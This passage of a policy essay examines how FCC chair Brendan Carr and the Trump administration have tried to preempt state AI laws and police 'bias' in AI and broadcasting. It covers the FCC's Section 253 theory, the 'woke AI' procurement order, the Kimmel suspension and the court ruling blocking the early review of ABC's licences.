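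The FTC took comments until 31 July. No final version appears to have been published by early December, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as "proposed" on 29 November. Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC reads the law, and a court would have to agree before any state law was struck down.

### Carr's route through infrastructure law

The FCC became involved before the executive order, on a different basis. In July 2025 the administration, in its AI Action Plan, asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act. Carr's response, in the FCC's *Carr Applauds President Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), was about American leadership in AI and did not mention bias or speech.

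Carr explained his legal theory on 16 September, at the Politico summit where he discussed Section 230. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC override state rules that prohibit telecommunications service. He described it more broadly, saying the agency could act if a state was "prohibiting the deployment of 'modern infrastructure'", Casper reported. He said the FCC would look for AI laws that "inhibit infrastructure build investment". At an industry conference later that month, he also cited Section 332, which covers mobile services, and said states might be regulating "a portion of AI services" too heavily, according to Route Fifty.

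On 30 September, the FCC issued a notice of inquiry about obstacles to building wired networks. The FCC uses such notices to gather public comment, and they don't change any rules. In paragraph 53, the FCC asked whether state or local laws that "govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wired telecommunications service. It also suggested that it could declare a whole category of state laws invalid without waiting for a company to complain about one.

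Business groups offered the most plausible case for using this power. The telecoms trade group INCOMPAS and the US Chamber of Commerce told the FCC that companies use AI to route calls, detect fraud and keep networks running. If a state banned AI from those tasks and a phone company could not operate without it, the company would have a reasonable claim under Section 253. But that would justify overriding a rule about telephone networks, and Colorado's rules on hiring and lending have little to do with those networks.

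Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the idea in *Reply Comments of the States* (2025). The states included Arizona, California, and Republican-led Utah and Tennessee. Their main objection was that AI is not a telecommunications service. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". A chatbot generates new content, so the states classed it as an "information service", over which the FCC has much less power. They cited a 2019 appeals court ruling that where the FCC "lacks the authority to regulate, it equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

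Feld traced part of this problem to the FCC's own deregulation. In 2017 the agency voted, with Carr's support, to treat broadband as an information service, which removed most of its authority over broadband companies. The FCC reversed that decision in 2024, but in January 2025 an appeals court held that broadband is an information service. Feld argued that if the FCC has little power over the broadband connection, it has even less over an AI application that runs on it. He thought Section 332 would not give the FCC this authority. He also thought the agency could not rely on its power over matters closely related to communications, because courts have refused to extend that power to what happens before or after a transmission.

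The states also argued that Section 253 applies only when a law actually or effectively prohibits service, and that the FCC had not identified an AI law that did. They pointed out that the notice never defined AI. Read literally, paragraph 53 could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. Carr was very unlikely to use it that way, but the example shows how little the FCC had done to limit the power it was considering.

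These objections are convincing. Supporters of preemption can point to some uses of AI inside telephone networks, but they need a much broader reading of Section 253 to preempt laws about AI models in general. By June 2026 the FCC was planning to use the section more conventionally, by giving states and cities four months to act on permit applications for wired networks, according to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*.

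Carr's public case and his legal case therefore rest on different harms. He says in public that state laws bias AI models, but Section 253 gives the FCC no power over biased speech. The FCC could not use the section against a state law that forced a chatbot to give slanted answers but did not affect any telephone service, though it could act against a law that stopped a company from running its network, whether or not that law had anything to do with ideology.

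### The disclosure standard

The executive order also requires Carr to open a proceeding to decide whether the FCC should adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Carr said that the FCC "welcomes" this direction.

The standard would do little about the bias he described. It could replace state laws that require developers to report risks or incidents, but not a duty to avoid discrimination in hiring, which isn't a reporting rule. Compelled disclosure is more closely connected to speech, since Trump also objected to state laws that make developers reveal information in violation of the First Amendment. But a federal standard would still require disclosure.

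The FCC would also need a statute that lets it write such a standard. Section 253 lets the agency remove state barriers to telecommunications service, which is different from regulating AI developers. A president cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld. Carr relied on a similar principle in 2024, when he argued that the FCC had no authority to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements.

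At a Senate hearing on 17 December 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked Carr whether Congress could preempt state AI laws or whether Trump and the agencies could do it themselves. Carr answered that the order asked for a proceeding and that the FCC would start one, adding, "We're open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). This was more cautious than his statement five days earlier, and it did not answer her question.

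Klobuchar then turned to Gomez, who doubted the agency's authority because the Communications Act does not mention AI. She said the FCC had nothing to preempt as long as the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework for AI, and noted that the agency had already sought comment on the subject. It had done so in its September inquiry about wired networks, which is separate from the proceeding Trump ordered.

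Under the order, the new proceeding was due 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list of "onerous" state AI laws. Press accounts differ on the deadline, and FedScoop counted the 90 days from the order itself, which would have meant 11 March 2026. Commerce was supposed to publish its list by that same date but still had not done so on 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so the FCC was not yet late. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FCC had opened the proceeding.

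Congress could settle the question of authority, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by then. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the ban would last three years. The bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that more protective state laws should survive, and her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

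## Whether the free-speech argument is applied consistently

Carr objects when governments decide what private companies may say. His critics answer that the Trump administration does the same through the AI it buys and the consumer law it enforces, and that Carr does it through his power over broadcasters.

### The order against "woke" AI

Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions on the large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that federal agencies may buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Its developer may not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless users ask for them or can easily find them. In the order, Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion a threat to reliable AI. His first example, an image generator that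 changed the race of the Founding Fathers, matches the Gemini episode that led Carr to call for "guardrails".

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to obtain from each vendor an acceptable use policy, user guides, a summary of the model's training and risks, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of political bias tests. If a vendor won't correct a violation, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and national security systems are exempt. In May the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies "must enforce" the two principles when they buy models.

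One of Vought's optional questions could test Carr's claim about state laws. Agencies may ask vendors whether they changed a model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. The answers could show whether Colorado or the EU had caused a developer to alter a model. Neither Carr nor Trump has demonstrated that this has happened.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to six AI companies on the day Trump signed the order. He argued that the government may not use its power to change what chatbots say, even if they are biased. He wrote that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have good reason to avoid answers that upset the administration, according to *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless"* (2025), published by his office. He also accused Republicans of ignoring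 a statement by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, but Republicans who worry about hidden slant had a reason to look into the claim.

Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objected that "ideological bias" is too vague a standard, so developers must guess what officials will accept. It cited Missouri's attorney general, who had accused four companies of bias because their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. If federal officials judged neutrality the same way, a vendor could lose a contract because its chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the president.

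The administration's best reply is that a government may choose what it buys. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public is speaking for itself and can reasonably want accurate, nonpartisan answers. Trump also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. In a 2013 case about federal grants to fight HIV, the Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not make grant recipients adopt its view of prostitution as their own. By that reasoning, the order is easiest to defend if it affects only the model an agency buys and leaves the developer free to offer the public a different one.

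Developers could comply with Trump's order by selling a separate government version of their models. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, suggested that some might release "anti-woke" chatbots to win federal business, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). But changing one model for everybody might be cheaper. Carr made the same argument against the EU's Digital Services Act, warning that companies would apply European moderation rules worldwide to save money. If that effect makes the European law a threat to free speech, it also counts against Trump's order.

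It is unclear whether Carr endorsed this order specifically. He applauded the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day, but did not mention bias in that statement. The order he praised in December 2025 was the later one on state laws. The critics' complaint about federal purchasing is therefore mainly about the administration, although Carr shares the administration's premise that ideological bias in AI is a problem for government.

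Agencies' contract decisions would provide the best evidence. If agencies gave every model the same political tests, published the results and rejected right-wing slant as readily as left-wing slant, the charge of censorship would be much weaker. A vendor that lost a contract because of its public chatbot's opinions would have a strong legal case.

The purchasing argument cannot justify the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on AI accuracy, which would apply to models sold to the public. Free Press, a media advocacy group, told the agency that it was trying to make itself "judge and jury over AI content" (*FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort*, 2026). The FTC could answer that it would punish only deception, which the First Amendment allows, but it would still have to decide which adjustments to a model are ideological and which correct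 an error. Free Press expects it to favour the administration's view. The agency's first enforcement cases, and a court's review of them, would show whether Free Press is right.

### Viewpoint diversity and official pressure

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to limit how large social media platforms moderate posts. Supporters of the laws said the platforms were silencing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and ranks posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. It said Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of views, though the government could still promote access to varied opinions in other ways, such as by enforcing competition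 law.

The AI guardrails Carr wanted in 2024 would have had much the same aim as the Texas law. He could argue that a chatbot differs from a newspaper. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, questioned whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves moderation decisions to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts gave AI output little protection, the federal government would have more freedom to demand balance, but states would also have more freedom to regulate what models produce, which would undercut Carr's complaint that state AI laws threaten free speech.

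Carr has also accepted promises about viewpoint from companies that needed his agency's approval. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit brought by Trump. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Gomez told senators in December 2025 that this was "completely unprecedented", according to Rev's transcript, *FCC Oversight Hearing*. She expected Carr's side to cite an ombudsman in an earlier Comcast merger, but said that ombudsman's job had been to protect the newsroom from its corporate owner. Carr can argue that Skydance made the promise voluntarily, and records of what FCC officials told the company in private would help show whether it did.

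*NRA v. Vullo* dealt with this kind of pressure. Maria Vullo, a New York regulator, had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Judges identify coercion by asking whether a company could reasonably take an official's words as a threat to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Carr's letter about NewsGuard mentioned consequences, but his power over the technology companies was doubtful, unlike his power over television stations.

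### The suspension of Jimmy Kimmel

On 15 September 2025 the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel said in his monologue that "the MAGA gang" was trying to portray the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk "as anything other than one of them". The next day, answering questions about social media at the Politico summit, Carr said that the First Amendment "protects almost all speech" and that more government control necessarily means less speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC chairman defends free speech rights after Kirk assassination* (2025).

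On 17 September Carr called Kimmel's comments "truly sick" on a conservative podcast. He said Kimmel appeared to be misleading the public about the killer's politics. Carr had some grounds for this complaint, because the suspect's mother had told prosecutors that her son had moved to the left. Carr then told the companies, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said they could "take action, frankly, on Kimmel", or there would be more work for the FCC. Within hours, the station owners Nexstar and Sinclair said they would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel returned on 23 September.

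At the Senate hearing on 17 December, Carr pointed to statements by Nexstar, Sinclair and Disney, ABC's owner, that they had made their own business decisions. He also denied having explicitly threatened to revoke a licence if ABC didn't fire Kimmel. The denial is literally correct, but he had reminded the companies that the FCC grants their licences and had told them what to do about Kimmel. When Markey asked whether he regretted the remark, Carr replied that his job was to enforce the law.

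The companies may have had other reasons to drop Kimmel, including angry viewers. Their internal messages from that day would show how much Carr's words influenced the decision. But an official's coercive threat can violate the First Amendment even if the company might have acted anyway. This episode meets the *Vullo* factors more clearly than the NewsGuard letter does. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the hearing, had called Carr's approach "dangerous as hell". He said ABC was free to fire Kimmel but the government could not force it to, and he condemned the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies on the same principle.

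### The dispute over ABC's licences

Pressure on broadcasters grew in 2026. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), Carr warned stations on 14 March that they would lose their licences if they failed to serve the public interest, after accusing them of "hoaxes and news distortions" about the war with Iran. In April Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of "an expectant widow". Two days later a gunman tried to attack a dinner the Trumps were attending, and on 27 April Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel.

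The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal by 28 May, at least two years early, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The FCC said it was investigating possible discrimination through Disney's DEI programmes, and NTD's *FCC Orders Early Review of Disney’s ABC Station Licenses* (2026) quoted it as calling early renewal "essential" under the public interest standard. Carr denied any political motive and blamed Disney's evasive answers to document requests. The National Association of Broadcasters called the order "unprecedented", according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026).

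In July, Carr said that the licence review would consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech in which Trump repeated his claims of rigged elections. That decision had nothing to do with discrimination in employment, which made Carr's explanation for the review harder to accept.

Disney sued in August. Carr objected that it was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" because the FCC had not decided whether to renew the licences (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*). This was a serious procedural argument, since courts usually wait for an agency's final decision. A former FCC chairman had warned in Brookings' *Not ‘deregulation’ but heavy-handed regulation at the Trump FCC* (2025) that Carr could pressure companies through investigations that never produced a decision they could appeal.

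Judge Loren AliKhan rejected Carr's objection on 25 November and temporarily blocked the review. She found that the threat of losing a licence was enough to chill "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026). The FCC had not used its power of early review for more than half a century. AliKhan counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders", according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). She also found that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation, which contradicts Carr's account.

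ABC's lawyers described how the pressure had changed its programmes. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television, and *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the elections.

The ruling is preliminary. AliKhan called it "not a close case", but she decided only that ABC was "likely to succeed" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She refused ABC's request to ban all informal threats because the network had not specified what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). The FCC said the part of the decision in ABC's favour was "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law".

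### Carr's public interest defence

Carr's main defence is that Congress requires broadcasters, which use public airwaves under a federal licence, to serve the public interest. Newspapers, cable channels and websites have no such duty. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked him at the hearing about a cruel social media post by Trump, he refused to "police speech on the internet".

The distinction has a basis in law. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made stations present opposing views, because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. The FCC abandoned its general requirement of balance in 1987, but the Court has never overruled *Red Lion*. Carr also told senators that Congress could change the public interest standard if lawmakers disliked it, and suggested auctioning licences without a public interest duty.

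Carr accused Democrats of inconsistency too. In 2018, twelve Democratic-caucus senators, including Markey, had asked the FCC to investigate the conservative broadcaster Sinclair over its news programmes. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, answered that a letter from lawmakers differs from a threat by the regulator. Kim was right about the legal difference, but the senators who signed the letter had still asked the regulator to act against a broadcaster over content.

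Carr's defence justifies some regulation of broadcasters, but it does not let him punish a programme just because he considers it contrary to the public interest. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor stations. Its news distortion policy requires evidence that a broadcaster deliberately distorted the news, and its hoax rule covers knowingly false reports of crimes or catastrophes that cause serious public harm. Carr told Senator Brian Schatz that satire outside those rules "is perfectly fine". Kimmel's remark, a comedian's aside, would be hard to bring under either rule.

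The defence also does not explain Carr's change of position since 2024. The AI disclosure rule he opposed that year applied to licensed broadcasters, and he warned that the legal theory behind it would turn the FCC into "the nation's speech police". A public interest standard that covers a comedian's jokes and a network's decision not to air a presidential speech has no clearer limit than the power he condemned, even if he was resisting a new rule then and is enforcing old ones now.

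Carr's defence, that broadcasters owe special duties because they hold licences, weakens his case on AI. AI developers hold no such licences, so by his reasoning they should be freer to build models that reflect their own views. The same reasoning protects NewsGuard and the companies that use its ratings.

A final judgment in the Disney case would do the most to settle the dispute over Carr's conduct. The FCC's internal records could show whether it would have ordered early licence renewals without Kimmel's jokes and Trump's demands. Its treatment of other broadcasters also matters. Brookings noted in February 2025 that Carr had investigated Comcast's diversity programmes but not Fox's, although Fox had promoted its own inclusion work to shareholders. If the FCC had similar evidence about several companies but ordered early renewals only for the one Trump was attacking, Carr's claim to be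 applying a neutral rule would be very hard to believe.
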